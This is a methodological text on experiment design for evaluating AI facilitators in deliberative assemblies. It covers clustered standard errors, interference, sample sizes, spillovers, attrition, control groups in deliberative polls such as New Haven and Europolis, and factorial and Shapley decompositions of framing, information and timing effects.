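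|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | No | Average treatment effect | Clustered |
| Existing | Yes | Average effect of switching a group's condition, with its members unchanged | Clustered |
| Randomly formed | No | Average treatment effect | Ordinary or clustered |
| Randomly formed | Yes | Average effect over all the groups each person could have joined | Clustered |

Suppose a city gives an AI's brief to some of its existing committees, and members read it alone and vote without discussion. The members don't influence one another, but those on the parks committee probably resemble one another more than they resemble those on the finance committee. Ten similar people provide less information than ten people drawn more widely, so the researcher must cluster the standard errors by committee. If the committees also discuss the brief, the discussion adds to the similarity. The estimate then applies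 to the committees as they are, and it could differ if the same people were grouped differently.

If the researcher instead forms groups at random and the members never interact, the study is equivalent to one that assigned individuals to conditions. Ordinary standard errors are then valid and more precise.

When members of randomly formed groups talk to one another, each person has a separate potential outcome for every possible set of companions. Suppose a person could be paired with any of three others, and would support the proposal in two of those pairings with an AI facilitator but in only one without it. The facilitator's average effect on her is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. Fu and colleagues define the estimand as the average of these individual effects over the population. It describes the AI's effect in randomly formed groups of strangers, so applying it to a committee whose members have worked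 together for years requires further argument.

In this last case, the common advice to "cluster at the level of randomization" is misleading. Because the researcher randomly assigned individuals to groups, the advice seems to allow ordinary standard errors. But a person's outcome depends on their companions as well as on the condition, and all members of a group share those companions. Fu and colleagues recommend clustering at the level of everything that determines a person's outcome, which in a discussion experiment is the group.

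In their simulations of 80 people in randomly formed groups of four, 95 percent confidence intervals based on ordinary standard errors contained the true effect only 83 percent of the time when members influenced one another. Intervals based on clustered standard errors contained it 92 percent of the time. Increasing the sample to 400 people raised the clustered intervals' coverage to 95 percent but left the ordinary intervals at 84 percent.

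Fu and colleagues also offer a test for interference in randomly formed groups. If members don't affect one another, people in the same group should be no more alike than strangers, and the intraclass correlation should be about zero. The researcher calculates it separately in each condition, because pooling the conditions would mistake the AI's effect for similarity within groups. In the simulations, the test detected interference 59 percent of the time with 80 people and 92 percent of the time with 200. (The paper's text gives a figure of 95 percent for 80 people, which doesn't match its table.)

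A study with 20 groups that passes this test could therefore easily have interference. A correlation also doesn't prove that members influenced each other, since it could come from the AI facilitator's messages, which differ between groups but are the same for everyone in a group. Clustering is necessary either way, and Fu and colleagues recommend it as the default.

### The Mendelberg experiment

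To see the difference in real data, Fu and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Tali Mendelberg and colleagues (2014). In the experiment, 470 people in 94 groups of five discussed the fairest principle for redistributing income and set a poverty line. The researchers varied the number of women in each group from zero to five and whether the group decided by majority or unanimously. They wanted to know how often women raised "care issues", such as the needs of children.

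The main regressions cover only the 157 women in the 64 groups that included both sexes. In these regressions, the effect of majority rule on how often a woman raised care issues grew by an estimated 0.367 with each additional woman in the group. Clustering raises the standard error by 23 percent, from 0.128 to 0.158, but the result is significant at the 5 percent level either way. When Fu and colleagues compared groups with three women to groups with one, the difference was significant at that level only without clustering.

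Mendelberg and colleagues had already clustered their standard errors, so the reanalysis supports their method. The intraclass correlations were 0.27 under unanimity and 0.18 under majority rule, and the test rejected the hypothesis of no interference at the 0.1 percent level. Because participants were randomly assigned to groups, the women in a group had no prior reason to be alike.

The reanalysis also shows that the estimand can depend on how a study weights groups of different kinds. Nineteen groups had one woman, and 16 had four. An average over women gives the second kind more than three times as much weight, because those groups contain 64 women and the first kind only 19. In that average, majority rule reduced a woman's speaking time by 0.88 minutes. When each kind of group counted equally, the reduction was 1.03 minutes. Researchers studying AI facilitators in committees of different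 sizes face the same choice and should make it in advance.

Sometimes only one condition involves groups. In a Colombian experiment, 159 car-parts firms received consulting in groups, individually or not at all. The original analysis clustered by firm. Fu and colleagues treated each consulting group as one cluster and each remaining firm as its own, which raised the standard error for group consulting from 1.66 to 1.94 on the main management score. The same approach would suit a study that compares AI-facilitated groups with people who decide alone.

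### How many groups a study needs

The cost of correlation within groups has a simple formula. If groups have *m* members and the intraclass correlation is ICC, then

Design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC.

Dividing the number of people by the design effect gives the number of independent people who would provide the same information. With 40 groups of 10 and an ICC of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the 400 people provide as much information as about 143 independent people. If the researcher assigns half of the groups to an AI and individual support starts at 50 percent, it must rise by at least about 22 points for the study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. A calculation that treated all 400 people as independent would give a minimum rise of 14 points.

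Recruiting more people into the same groups helps very little. The table keeps the ICC at 0.2.

| Groups | Members in each | People | Design effect | Equivalent independent people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 2.8 | 143 |
| 40 | 100 | 4,000 | 20.8 | 192 |
| 80 | 5 | 400 | 1.8 | 222 |

With an ICC of 0.2, 40 groups can never provide more information than 40/0.2 = 200 independent people, however large the groups become. Spreading the original 400 people over 80 groups of five provides more. But Fu and colleagues caution that people may interact more intensely in small groups, which would raise the ICC, and an effect in groups of five may not hold in groups of 100.

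The ICC is hard to guess beforehand. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most values fall between 0 and 0.20. Discussion groups may have higher values because their members try to persuade each other. In the Mendelberg experiment, the correlations for women's speaking time were 0.31 and 0.39. A group that talks until everyone agrees has an ICC near 1 for its members' final opinions, so each group counts as one person.

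When the outcome is a single decision per group, the group is the observation and the design effect drops out. The number of groups needed in each condition is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the passage rates in the two conditions, 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5 percent level and 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give this formula for individuals, and it works in the same way for groups. Detecting a rise in passage from 50 to 60 percent takes

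7.85 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01 ≈ 385 groups per condition.

Detecting a rise from 50 to 75 percent takes about 55 groups per arm. The first study needs 770 groups in total, which would mean nearly 78,000 people in 101-member assemblies but 2,310 in groups of three. This is one reason so many experiments on AI facilitators use groups of three.

Measuring individual opinions requires fewer groups than measuring group decisions. To detect a rise in individual support from 50 to 60 percent in groups of ten with an ICC of 0.2, a researcher needs 385 × 2.8 = 1,078 people per condition, or 108 groups instead of 385. But a ten-point rise in support may change the chance that the proposal passes by more or less than ten points.

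Existing experiments are small by this standard. The hiring experiment had 46 groups per condition, which gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 33 percent only if the rise is at least about 28 percentage points. *Too Late to Prune* (2026) tested generative AI in creative decisions with 450 students in 150 teams, 30 teams in each of five conditions. It could reliably detect a difference between any two conditions only if the difference was at least about 0.74 standard deviations. Naqvi and colleagues report that comparisons between two active teaching methods often find differences of only 0.1 to 0.3. If the effects of an AI and a human facilitator differ by 0.2 standard deviations, a study needs about 393 groups of each kind to detect the difference reliably.

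Measuring opinions before the discussion can reduce the number of groups a study needs. In one of Fu and colleagues' simulations, adjusting for the characteristics of members and groups cut the typical error of the estimate from 0.65 to 0.45, about the same improvement as doubling the number of groups. They designed the simulated outcomes to depend on those characteristics, so a real study might gain less.

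### Leaks between groups

All of these calculations assume that influence stays inside the group. If members of AI-facilitated groups repeat the AI's arguments to friends in baseline groups, the baseline groups' decisions become more like those of the AI groups, and the estimated effect shrinks. Suppose the AI raises the passage rate from 50 to 60 percent, but these conversations raise the baseline to 53. The study will measure an effect of seven points instead of ten, and will need about 780 groups per condition instead of 385 to detect it.

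Spillovers can also make an effect look too large. If two neighbourhood assemblies compete for one city grant and the AI helps one write a better bid, the other does worse than it would have if neither had used the AI. The difference between them then overstates what the AI adds. In a network simulation by Aronow and colleagues, ignoring spillovers cut the estimated effect by 40 percent when the spillovers reinforced the treatment and roughly doubled it when they worked against the treatment.

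Researchers can prevent some leaks by controlling the setting. In *Too Late to Prune*, participants sat at partitioned workstations and could talk only through the experiment's chat. For groups in the same town or company, *Inspection-Guided Randomization* (Wang, Kizilcec and Baiocchi, 2024) suggests generating many possible random assignments, scoring each by how much contact it allows between conditions, and discarding the worst. The researcher then preregisters the remaining list and draws one assignment from it at random. The significance test must use the same list. Keeping friends in the same condition reduces contact between conditions but can leave them less balanced, because friends tend to be alike.

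At many deliberative events, small groups draw up questions and then gather in a shared plenary session to hear experts answer them. If half of the groups have an AI facilitator, everyone hears the questions it helped to write, which usually makes the two conditions more alike. Holding a separate plenary for each condition prevents this, but one persuasive answer in the AI condition's plenary would then affect every group in that condition, and adding small groups would not average it out. A deliberative poll with 16 small groups, like one held in New Haven, may then have closer to two independent units than 16. The safest design is to randomize whole events.

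If an AI remembers earlier groups, the groups are no longer independent, even if their members never meet. Suppose an early group comes up with an argument against the proposal, and the AI passes it on to every later group. The estimated effect could be too high or too low, depending on what the AI picked up. Even a correlation of 0.02 between the decisions of 385 groups gives a design effect of 1 + 384 × 0.02 = 8.7, so they provide only about as much information as 44 independent groups. Researchers can avoid this by clearing the AI's memory after each group. If learning is part of the product, they can run several copies with separate memories, randomly assign groups to copies and treat each copy as a cluster.

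### Groups that fall apart

When one member leaves, a study can lose the whole group. If each member has an independent 5 percent chance of leaving, 86 percent of three-person groups remain complete, but only 60 percent of ten-person groups do. If the chance is 1 percent, 36 percent of 101-person groups remain complete. The hiring experiment lost 42 groups this way. *Too Late to Prune* lost two of its 150 teams, both to technical failures.

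If the AI affects who leaves, the groups that remain in the two conditions are no longer comparable. Suppose each condition has 100 groups and the AI has no effect on votes, so 50 groups in each would pass the proposal. But the AI irritates opponents, and 20 groups that would have voted no fall apart. Of the 80 that remain, 50 pass the proposal, or 62.5 percent, so the AI seems to have raised passage by 12.5 percentage points. If the AI instead holds together divided groups that would have collapsed without it, and those groups vote no, it seems to have lowered passage.

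The researcher can limit these losses by randomizing only after all members have arrived, and by keeping incomplete groups in the analysis under whatever rule a real committee would use for absent members. If some groups never reach a decision, the researcher can calculate the result twice, assuming first that they all voted no and then that they all voted yes. In the example, the passage rate with the AI would be 50 percent if all 20 missing groups had voted no and 70 percent if all had voted yes, so the AI's effect is between 0 and +20 points. This range is wide, but it includes the true effect, which is zero.

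### One model and one prompt

All 385 AI-facilitated groups in the city experiment had the same model and prompt, so the confidence interval is too narrow for any claim about AI facilitators in general. If the developers tried 20 prompts and used only the most effective one in the experiment, the estimate will also be higher than the effect an ordinary organizer should expect.

Suppose a study estimates that one AI raises the passage rate by 10 points, with a standard error of 3.6, and that true effects across plausible models and prompts have a standard deviation of 6 points. As an estimate of the average effect across these versions, the result has a standard error of √(3.6² + 6²) ≈ 7 and a 95 percent interval from −4 to +24 points. If the researcher instead divides the same 385 groups among six randomly chosen versions and again finds a 10-point average effect, the standard error falls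 to √(3.6² + 6²/6) ≈ 4.35, and the interval runs from about +1.5 to +18.5. This design needs no extra participants, but it estimates each version's effect much less precisely.

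## What control groups in deliberative polls can show

Researchers have used deliberative polls since 1994 to measure how organized discussion changes public opinion. *Considered Opinions*, by Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, describes the first, in which 301 people met in Manchester, England, to talk about crime. Later organizers have tried several kinds of control group. Their experience is useful to anyone evaluating an AI-run assembly, because participants in both kinds of event go through many things at once, any of which could change their minds.

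### What participants go through

In a deliberative poll, organizers interview a random sample of the public and invite people from it to an event, usually paying them to attend. Those who accept receive a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. At the event, they discuss the proposals in small groups and question panels of experts who disagree. Under the guidelines that Gelauff and colleagues summarize, moderators don't give opinions, take a show of hands or correct false statements. At the end, participants privately answer the same questions as in the first interview. They don't have to agree or vote, so the poll measures opinions without producing a group decision.

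As Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues point out in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, the treatment in a deliberative poll is everything between the first interview and the last questionnaire. An invitation may prompt people to read the briefing and talk about the issue with family and colleagues, who often share their views. At the event, they also talk in corridors and over meals. Any of this could change their opinions, even if the formal discussions had no effect.

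### The comparisons, from weakest to strongest

Researchers have compared participants' answers with their earlier answers and with those of people who declined to attend, a fresh random sample, and people randomly assigned to another condition. Farrar and colleagues call the decliners and the fresh sample "quasi control groups" because people were not randomly assigned to them.

| Comparison | What it allows for | What can still bias it |
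|---|---|---|
| Participants before and after | Stable differences between people | News events, repeated questioning, participants who leave early |
| People who declined to attend | News that affects everyone | Self-selection, decliners who refuse a second interview |
| A fresh random sample at the end | News that affects everyone | Self-selection, repeated questioning of participants only |
| Random assignment of people who agreed to attend | News and self-selection | Dropout after assignment, contact between conditions |

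Self-selection is a problem because people who give up a weekend to discuss policy may differ from those who don't. Let *d* be the gap in final opinions that would have existed between these two kinds of people without the event. Comparing participants with decliners gives an estimate that is wrong by *d*. A fresh sample includes some people who would have attended if invited, so if they make up a share *q* of the public, the error is

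Bias = (1 − *q*) × *d*.

If only 13 percent of people are willing to attend, using a fresh sample as the control group instead of decliners removes just 13 percent of the bias. Researchers also know what decliners thought at the start, so they can subtract the initial difference between decliners and attendees. This still leaves a bias if the two groups would have changed by different amounts without the event.

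Before-and-after data can show patterns in small groups. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues examined 2,601 group-issue pairs from 21 deliberative polls. They found no routine or strong tendency for groups to converge, become more extreme or move towards the views of their better-off, better-educated or male members. That is reassuring about the format as a whole, but a moderator could still have moved a particular group in one of these ways.

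### The New Haven experiment

J-PAL's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States* describes the New Haven poll of March 2002 as the first study to evaluate deliberative polling rigorously with a randomized trial. Farrar and colleagues interviewed 1,032 people from New Haven, Connecticut, and the surrounding towns, and 133 came to the event. The issues were the level of service at the local airport and whether towns should share property-tax revenue from new businesses.

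The researchers randomly divided participants into 16 small groups. They randomly chose eight groups, with 64 people, to discuss the airport on Saturday morning and revenue sharing in the afternoon. The other eight, with 68 people, discussed the issues in the opposite order. Everyone returned to both issues on Sunday. Participants answered the questions three times: in the first telephone interview, after the Saturday morning session, and at the end of the weekend.

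The middle survey is the most informative. By then, everyone had received the invitation and briefing and attended a session, but each half of the sample had discussed only one issue. Any difference between the halves on revenue sharing, beyond chance, is therefore the effect of discussing revenue sharing instead of the airport. Every group eventually discussed both issues, so nobody had to miss a discussion for the experiment.

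The table shows average opinions on scales from −1 to 1. Higher numbers mean more support for the first option in each row.

| Opinion | Issue discussed first | First interview | After the first session | End of the weekend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding airport service over ending it | Airport | 0.500 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Expanding airport service over ending it | Revenue sharing | 0.577 | 0.493 | 0.526 |
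| Voluntary or state-encouraged sharing over local control | Airport | −0.074 | −0.086 | 0.232 |
| Voluntary or state-encouraged sharing over local control | Revenue sharing | −0.153 | 0.160 | 0.250 |
| Voluntary or state-encouraged sharing over mandatory sharing | Airport | 0.172 | 0.211 | 0.432 |
| Voluntary or state-encouraged sharing over mandatory sharing | Revenue sharing | 0.160 | 0.244 | 0.342 |

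Between the first interview and the middle survey, support for non-mandatory sharing over local control rose by 0.313 among people who had discussed sharing and fell by 0.012 among those who had discussed the airport. The estimated effect is the difference between these changes, 0.325, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.17 to 0.48. Allowing for similarity within the small groups would widen the interval, but it would still be above zero with an intraclass correlation of 0.2.

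Each half of the sample had its own expert panel on Saturday, so one persuasive expert could have caused the difference. But when the other half later discussed revenue sharing, its support rose by 0.318, almost exactly as much. This second comparison isolates the effect less well because it also covers Sunday's discussion of both issues, but it makes it less likely that one unusual panel explains the result. The invitation, the briefing and conversations at home seem to have contributed very little to this change.

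The results for the other revenue-sharing scale are weaker. Discussing the issue first made little detectable difference by the middle survey. Over the rest of the weekend, support for non-mandatory over mandatory sharing rose by 0.221 in the half that discussed the issue second and by 0.097 in the half that had discussed it first. Farrar and colleagues report a p-value of 0.007 for this difference, but the value calculated from their standard errors is about 0.07.

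Support for airport expansion fell by 0.168 among people who had discussed it and by 0.085 among those who had not yet done so. Neither half changed much afterwards. Farrar and colleagues conclude that most of the change probably came from reading and conversation before the weekend. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The confidence interval for the difference of 0.083 runs from a fall of about 0.27 to a rise of 0.11, so discussion could have had no effect, or a larger one than the whole sample's net fall of 0.106. The fall among people who had not yet discussed the airport was not significant either.

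They explain the difference between the issues by suggesting that people had already thought about the airport. In the previous year, the main local newspaper had published 74 articles on airport expansion and mentioned revenue sharing only seven times. At the first interview, participants correctly answered 39 percent of the factual questions about the airport and 25 percent of those about revenue sharing. By the middle survey, people who had discussed revenue sharing had improved by 40 percentage points on that subject, and the others by six. On the airport, people who had discussed it had improved by 16 points, and the others by nine.

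An assembly may therefore change its mind less about a familiar issue, but two issues are too few to establish a rule, and each knowledge score is based on only two questions. Farrar and colleagues also appear to have built their opinion scales after seeing which way people's opinions shifted. That would exaggerate the total change more than the difference between the randomized halves, but a preregistered scale would have been better.

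Participants did not vote as a group, but their rankings show which option would have won. On the airport, expanding service would have beaten each alternative in a majority vote at all three surveys, so the fall in support would not have changed the decision. On revenue sharing, the winner changed from state incentives to a voluntary agreement between towns, and in each half it changed during the period when that half first discussed the issue. If the two halves had voted at the middle survey, they would have chosen different policies from each other.

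Discussion also made participants' rankings more likely to fit one common ordering of the options, such as from local control to mandatory sharing. Farrar and colleagues calculated the largest share of people whose rankings fit a single ordering. In the half that discussed revenue sharing first, this share rose from 47 to 78 percent by the middle survey, compared with a rise from 56 to 63 percent in the other half. This could make a decision depend less on the order of the votes, because when rankings don't fit a common ordering, majorities may prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

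### Information without discussion

Everyone in New Haven received the briefing, so the experiment can't show what the briefing would have done alone. *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse* (Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues, 2020) tested this in Tanzania with a survey of 2,000 adults. Some people watched a documentary about the country's natural gas, and others also attended a two-day deliberation with experts. Both groups learned a similar amount about gas policy. The documentary alone had no detectable effect on opinions, but the deliberation did. For example, it sharply lowered support for distributing gas revenue to households as cash.

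Because of the random assignment, this is better evidence than a comparison with decliners, although the deliberation still combined expert answers with group discussion. Researchers also looked for spillovers to people who lived in the same communities but had not taken part, and found none, according to Birdsall, Fishkin and colleagues (2017), in *How should Tanzania use its natural gas?*

The Tanzanian result complicates the explanation from New Haven, where people who learned more also changed their opinions more. If learning facts were enough to change opinions, the documentary should have changed them too. *Response to 'Lessons from the Virtual Agora Project'* (Briand, 2006) describes a study in which people who did not discuss an issue learned as much about it as people who did. An AI briefing could therefore raise an assembly's test scores without affecting its vote, and equal scores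 would not show that two facilitators had equal influence.

Another possibility is that people mainly need time to think. In *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation*, Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues recruited several hundred constituents of two US senators and randomly assigned them to discuss immigration reform online, deliberate individually or only receive information. Discussion had more benefits than individual deliberation on several measures. Evaluators could copy this design to test whether an assembly needs a discussion at all.

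### The dispute over what counts as an experiment

In 2007, the political scientist Arthur Lupia objected in *The problems of deliberative polls* that the website for Tomorrow's Europe, a deliberative poll about the European Union, called the poll an experiment without mentioning a control group. He argued that an experiment requires random assignment. He also wanted researchers to find out which parts of a poll were effective and to compare participants with non-participants weeks and months later. Because up to about 85 percent of people invited to polls such as New Haven's had declined to attend, he recommended short interviews with people who had declined.

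Lupia accepted that deliberative polls could be beneficial under specific conditions. His most serious accusation was that the leading advocates of the polls did not share their data, so that, to his knowledge, no independent researcher had been able to verify their causal claims. *Fishkin and Luskin reply to Lupia* lists 11 scholars who had analysed some of the data. At least three of them, Farrar, Green and Jowell, had written papers on deliberative polls with Fishkin and Luskin, so they were not the independent third parties that Lupia had in mind. Fishkin and Luskin admitted that they had been slow to release data because they wanted to publish from it first. They said they had offered some to Lupia and never received a request.

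The day before the poll began, Fishkin and Luskin (2007) explained in *Deliberative polling* that they would measure the effect of deliberation by comparing participants' views before and after. Lupia was right that this comparison is not an experiment. But the criticism doesn't apply to all deliberative polls, since the New Haven experiment had already used random assignment to separate the effect of discussion from that of the rest of the process.

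Another critic, Clive Mathews, argued that the people who attended Tomorrow's Europe liked the EU more than the public did. In openDemocracy's *Representativeness*, Fishkin replied that the 362 participants and the full sample of 3,500 differed on policy questions by only 4 percent of the largest possible difference, though he accepted that participants may have liked the EU slightly more. That 4 percent is nearly as large as the entire change on the airport in New Haven, which was about 5 percent of the scale. Even identical opinions at the start would not show that the two groups were equally open to persuasion.

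### Europolis

Europolis, held near Brussels in May 2009, had the kind of control group that Lupia had asked for. As Sanders explains in *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment* (2012), the organizers interviewed 3,000 people across the EU and invited a random 600 of them, of whom 348 attended. For the control group, they interviewed a separate sample of 1,300 people in April and managed to interview 729 of them again in August.

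Compared with the controls, participants became more liberal on immigration, greener on climate change and more favourable to the EU. The estimate is the change among participants minus the change among controls. This corrects for stable differences between the groups and for events that affected both equally, including the European Parliament election in June. The estimate would still be biased if participants would have changed more than controls anyway. Sanders adjusted for known characteristics but acknowledged that nobody could know whether people willing to attend were more open to changing their minds.

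Participants answered questions in April, on arrival, at the end of the event and in August, while controls answered only in April and August. There is therefore no control data to compare with the change during the event, and by August participants had answered the questions twice as many times as controls. The August comparison also leaves out the 44 percent of the original control group who gave no second interview.

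The organizers could have dealt with self-selection by comparing all 600 people they randomly invited, including the 252 who stayed away, with people from the same sample who were not invited. If opinion had shifted 5.8 points more among those invited, the effect on the 58 percent who attended would have been 5.8 / 0.58 = 10 points, provided the invitation had no effect on those who stayed home. *Means, Motive, & Opportunity in Becoming Informed about Politics* describes a deliberation experiment that similarly kept people in the analysis even if they had said they would not attend a session.

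Sanders tested five explanations for the changes: self-selection, greater knowledge, the quality of discussion, pressure to conform within small groups, and the influence of others at the event, such as experts. None was satisfactory. A control group can show that an event probably changed opinions without showing which part of it was responsible.

### America in One Room

The first America in One Room brought 523 registered voters to Dallas in September 2019. A survey company recruited them and a control group of 844 from the same panel, but did not randomly divide people who had agreed to attend between the two groups. A year later, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points among participants and by 3.8 points among controls. By then, most of the participants' changes on policy had faded. The organizers suggest that deliberation made people more engaged citizens. In the survey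 just before the election, they found only one significant route from the event to an intended Biden vote, which was through changes in policy views. It raised the probability of such a vote by only about 2 points. In the survey after the election, following the campaign more closely was also a significant route to a reported Biden vote. Most of the gap in voting intentions is unexplained, and self-selection remains a possible cause.

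A second poll in 2021, on climate and energy, replaced human moderators with an automated online platform. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025) reports on 962 participants in 104 small groups and a control group of 661. The organizers drew the two samples separately from one panel and weighted them to be comparable. The control group answered almost the same questions before the event, after it, and a year later, which is better timing than in Europolis. Participants' views changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions. On 22 of the 27 questions that sharply divided the parties, the change differed significantly from the control group's, and Republicans and Democrats moved closer together across the 27.

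The one-year result is harder to interpret. In October 2022, participation had no strong overall effect on whether people wanted Democrats to control Congress. But for people who considered climate the most important issue, support for Democratic control was about 10 percent higher among participants than among controls. For those who did not consider it important, participants were 23 percent less likely than controls to support Democratic control. The researchers conclude that deliberation led people to vote more in line with their policy priorities.

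This analysis may be biased because the researchers measured the importance of climate after the event, which may have changed it. Suppose the event made climate more important to people who already supported Democrats and less important to people who already supported Republicans. Participants who cared about climate would then be more Democratic than controls who cared about it, and participants who didn't care would be less Democratic than controls who didn't, even if nobody had changed their vote. Adjusting for party and earlier policy views reduces this problem but can't rule it out. The researchers found no similar pattern for crime or democracy, but participants had not discussed those issues, so this doesn't rule out the problem for climate.

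### Does any comparison isolate the automated moderator?

America in One Room can't show what the automated moderator added, because its control group had no discussion. Participants rated the platform at least as highly as participants in other projects had rated human moderators, but those were different people at different events.

The Stanford platform manages the speaking queue, prompts quiet participants, limits how long each person can talk, shows arguments that organizers have approved in advance, and lets the group vote on when to move on. It also analyzes the conversation and can suggest an argument that the group has barely discussed. It doesn't summarize the discussion and has no moderator character. An AI that summarizes people's views, like the ones in the charity experiment, has more opportunities to influence them, so good results for this platform don't show that such an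 AI is safe.

The best evidence on replacing human moderators comes from a Finnish trial that found similar opinion shifts in person, on ordinary video calls and on an automated platform. Herne and Grönlund report that it had 671 participants, and Sitra's *671 Finns took part in the Citizens' Parliament* reports that opinion moved towards a more liberal drug policy. Random assignment deals with self-selection. But if each format had a third of the participants, even an estimated difference of zero between two formats would have a 95 percent confidence interval extending 0.19 standard deviations either way, and further after allowing for similarity within groups.

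The Finnish trial also doesn't isolate the moderator's effect, since the automated format came with its own software. Gelauff and colleagues describe a trial in Nepal that assigned people to in-person discussion or to an audio-only version of the platform. The findings were mostly similar, but the trial changed the setting and the moderator together. In Norway, researchers had two groups discuss different topics on the platform and used each as the control for the other. As in New Haven, this isolates the effect of discussing a topic, but not the effect of the automated moderator, because both groups had one.

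To isolate the moderator's effect, researchers would need to keep the platform, the agenda and the displayed arguments the same, and randomly assign whether a human or an automated system controls the prompts and timing in each group. They could also test single features, for example by turning off the suggested arguments in half of the groups. None of the published comparisons described here does either. The evidence supports only the claim that a complete automated format can produce opinion shifts similar to those in some human-moderated formats.

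### Evaluating an AI-run assembly

An evaluator could adapt the New Haven design to an assembly with two proposals. Half of the groups would have an AI facilitator for the first proposal and a human for the second, and the other half would have the reverse. The briefing, software and expert answers would be the same for everyone. Each group would vote on the first proposal before starting the second. Deliberative polls don't require this, but a study of decisions does. The first vote gives the cleanest comparison because members may have picked up habits from their first facilitator by the time of the second vote.

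The evaluator should recruit people before telling them who will facilitate, since some may refuse to attend an AI-run meeting. A survey on arrival, which Europolis had and New Haven lacked, would separate changes at home from changes at the event. To measure the effect of the whole event, the evaluator could randomly assign some people who had agreed to attend to a later date and survey them on the same schedule as everyone else. Those assigned to the later date would be a better control group than people who declined to attend.

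Suppose support for the first proposal rises by 12 percentage points in groups with the AI, 10 points in groups with a human facilitator, and 1 point among people waiting for the later date. The estimated effect of the AI-run event is then 11 points compared with no event, but only 2 points compared with an event run by a human. A company that advertised its AI as moving opinion by 11 points would be crediting the AI with the effects of the briefing, the experts and the other participants.

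The evaluator should keep people who fail to turn up in the analysis under their assigned condition, and survey them afterwards wherever possible. The evaluator should avoid comparing only participants who found the AI helpful or became interested in the issue, because the AI may have affected who ended up in that group. The published data should include the facilitator's prompts and software version along with the votes. Stanford's platform changed repeatedly between 2018 and 2025, and a result for one version may not hold for the next.

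## Separating the effects of framing, information selection and timing

A trial that replaces a human facilitator with an AI can show that the replacement changed how assemblies vote, but not which aspect of the AI's behavior caused the change. Organizers need to know the cause because the remedies differ. If the AI slanted the wording of a brief, an editor could fix it. If it left out facts, organizers could use a checklist of what every brief must contain. If its last-minute summaries moved the vote, the city could bar it from writing in the final ten minutes.

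### Changing one channel and leaving the others alone

Suppose the assembly's proposal is a new tram line. A researcher can change only the framing by stating the same facts in different words. One brief might give the cost as $12 million a year for the city, and another as $40 a year for each household. The two figures give readers the same information only if they know that the city has 300,000 households, so both briefs should include that number.

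To change only the selection, the researcher swaps some facts for others and keeps the tone and length the same, for example by replacing a sentence on maintenance costs with an equally dry one on passenger numbers. To change only the timing, the researcher presents the same content at a different time or in a different order.

Many studies of "framing" do not keep to this definition. *Framing Matters* (2026) criticizes research on language models for mixing framing with persuasion or with changes in the facts. Part of the confusion comes from political science, where the word has two meanings (Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues, *When AI Rewrites the News*, 2026). Equivalency frames present the same facts in more positive or negative terms. Emphasis frames change which considerations seem to matter, which is easiest to do by adding some facts and dropping others. For measuring an AI's influence,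 it is clearer to call any change in the facts presented a change of selection.

A causal graph, with arrows from causes to effects, helps show what each kind of experiment can reveal. Arrows run from the AI's model and instructions to the framing, selection and timing of its messages. Each of these affects members' opinions, both directly and through what members say to one another. Opinions affect votes, and the voting rule turns the votes into a decision. Other arrows run from members' knowledge and motivation before the meeting to the discussion and their opinions. In a live meeting, the graph also has a loop, because the AI's next message depends on what members have just said.

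Randomly assigning groups to have the AI or not measures the AI's total effect on the decision, through all channels combined. To measure the effect of one channel, such as framing, the researcher has to set that channel directly.

### Randomizing every combination

A factorial design separates the effects of several channels at once by randomly assigning each group to one combination of settings. For example, if civil servants and an AI each wrote a brief, a researcher could make two more, one with the civil servants' facts in the AI's wording and one with the AI's facts in the civil servants' wording. Each of the four briefs would then go to a randomly chosen quarter of the assemblies.

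| Passage rate | Civil servants' wording | AI's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Civil servants' facts | 50% | 54% |
| AI's facts | 58% | 70% |

Switching from the civil servants' brief to the AI's raises the passage rate by 20 percentage points, from 50 to 70 percent. The AI's wording adds 4 points with the civil servants' facts but 12 with its own. The AI's facts add 8 points in the civil servants' wording and 16 in the AI's. If the effects of wording and facts were independent, the proposal would pass 62 percent of the time with the AI's brief (50 + 4 + 8). The interaction between them accounts for the other 8 points, possibly because vivid wording helps more when the facts are strong.

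The design is efficient because every assembly provides evidence on both channels. Detecting the average effect of wording, which is 8 points, with 80 percent probability takes about 290 assemblies for each brief, or 1,170 in total. The same assemblies can be used to measure the average effect of the facts. The interaction is also 8 points, but detecting it takes about 4,700 assemblies because it is a difference between two differences, which makes its standard error twice as large. A study of realistic size will often be unable to tell whether the channels interact.

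Adding timing as a third channel gives eight combinations instead of four. The total number of assemblies can stay the same if the researcher only wants average effects, but each combination then has half as many assemblies.

### Dividing the effect between the channels

People will want to know how much of the 20 points came from wording and how much from facts. If the researcher counts wording first, it gets 4 points and the facts get 16. If the facts go first, they get 8 and wording gets 12. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain, averages over the possible orders:

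Framing = (4 + 12) / 2 = 8 points

Information = (16 + 8) / 2 = 12 points.

The shares add up to 20, and a channel that never changed anything would get zero. (The same method can divide an effect between people or organizations, which raises further questions.) With three channels there are six orders. If R stands for the passage rate with the AI's version of the listed channels, framing's share is

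⅓[R(F) − R(none)] + ⅙[R(F, I) − R(I)] + ⅙[R(F, T) − R(T)] + ⅓[R(F, I, T) − R(I, T)],

where F, I and T are framing, information and timing. The weights are the proportions of orders in which framing comes first, comes right after one of the other channels, or comes last.

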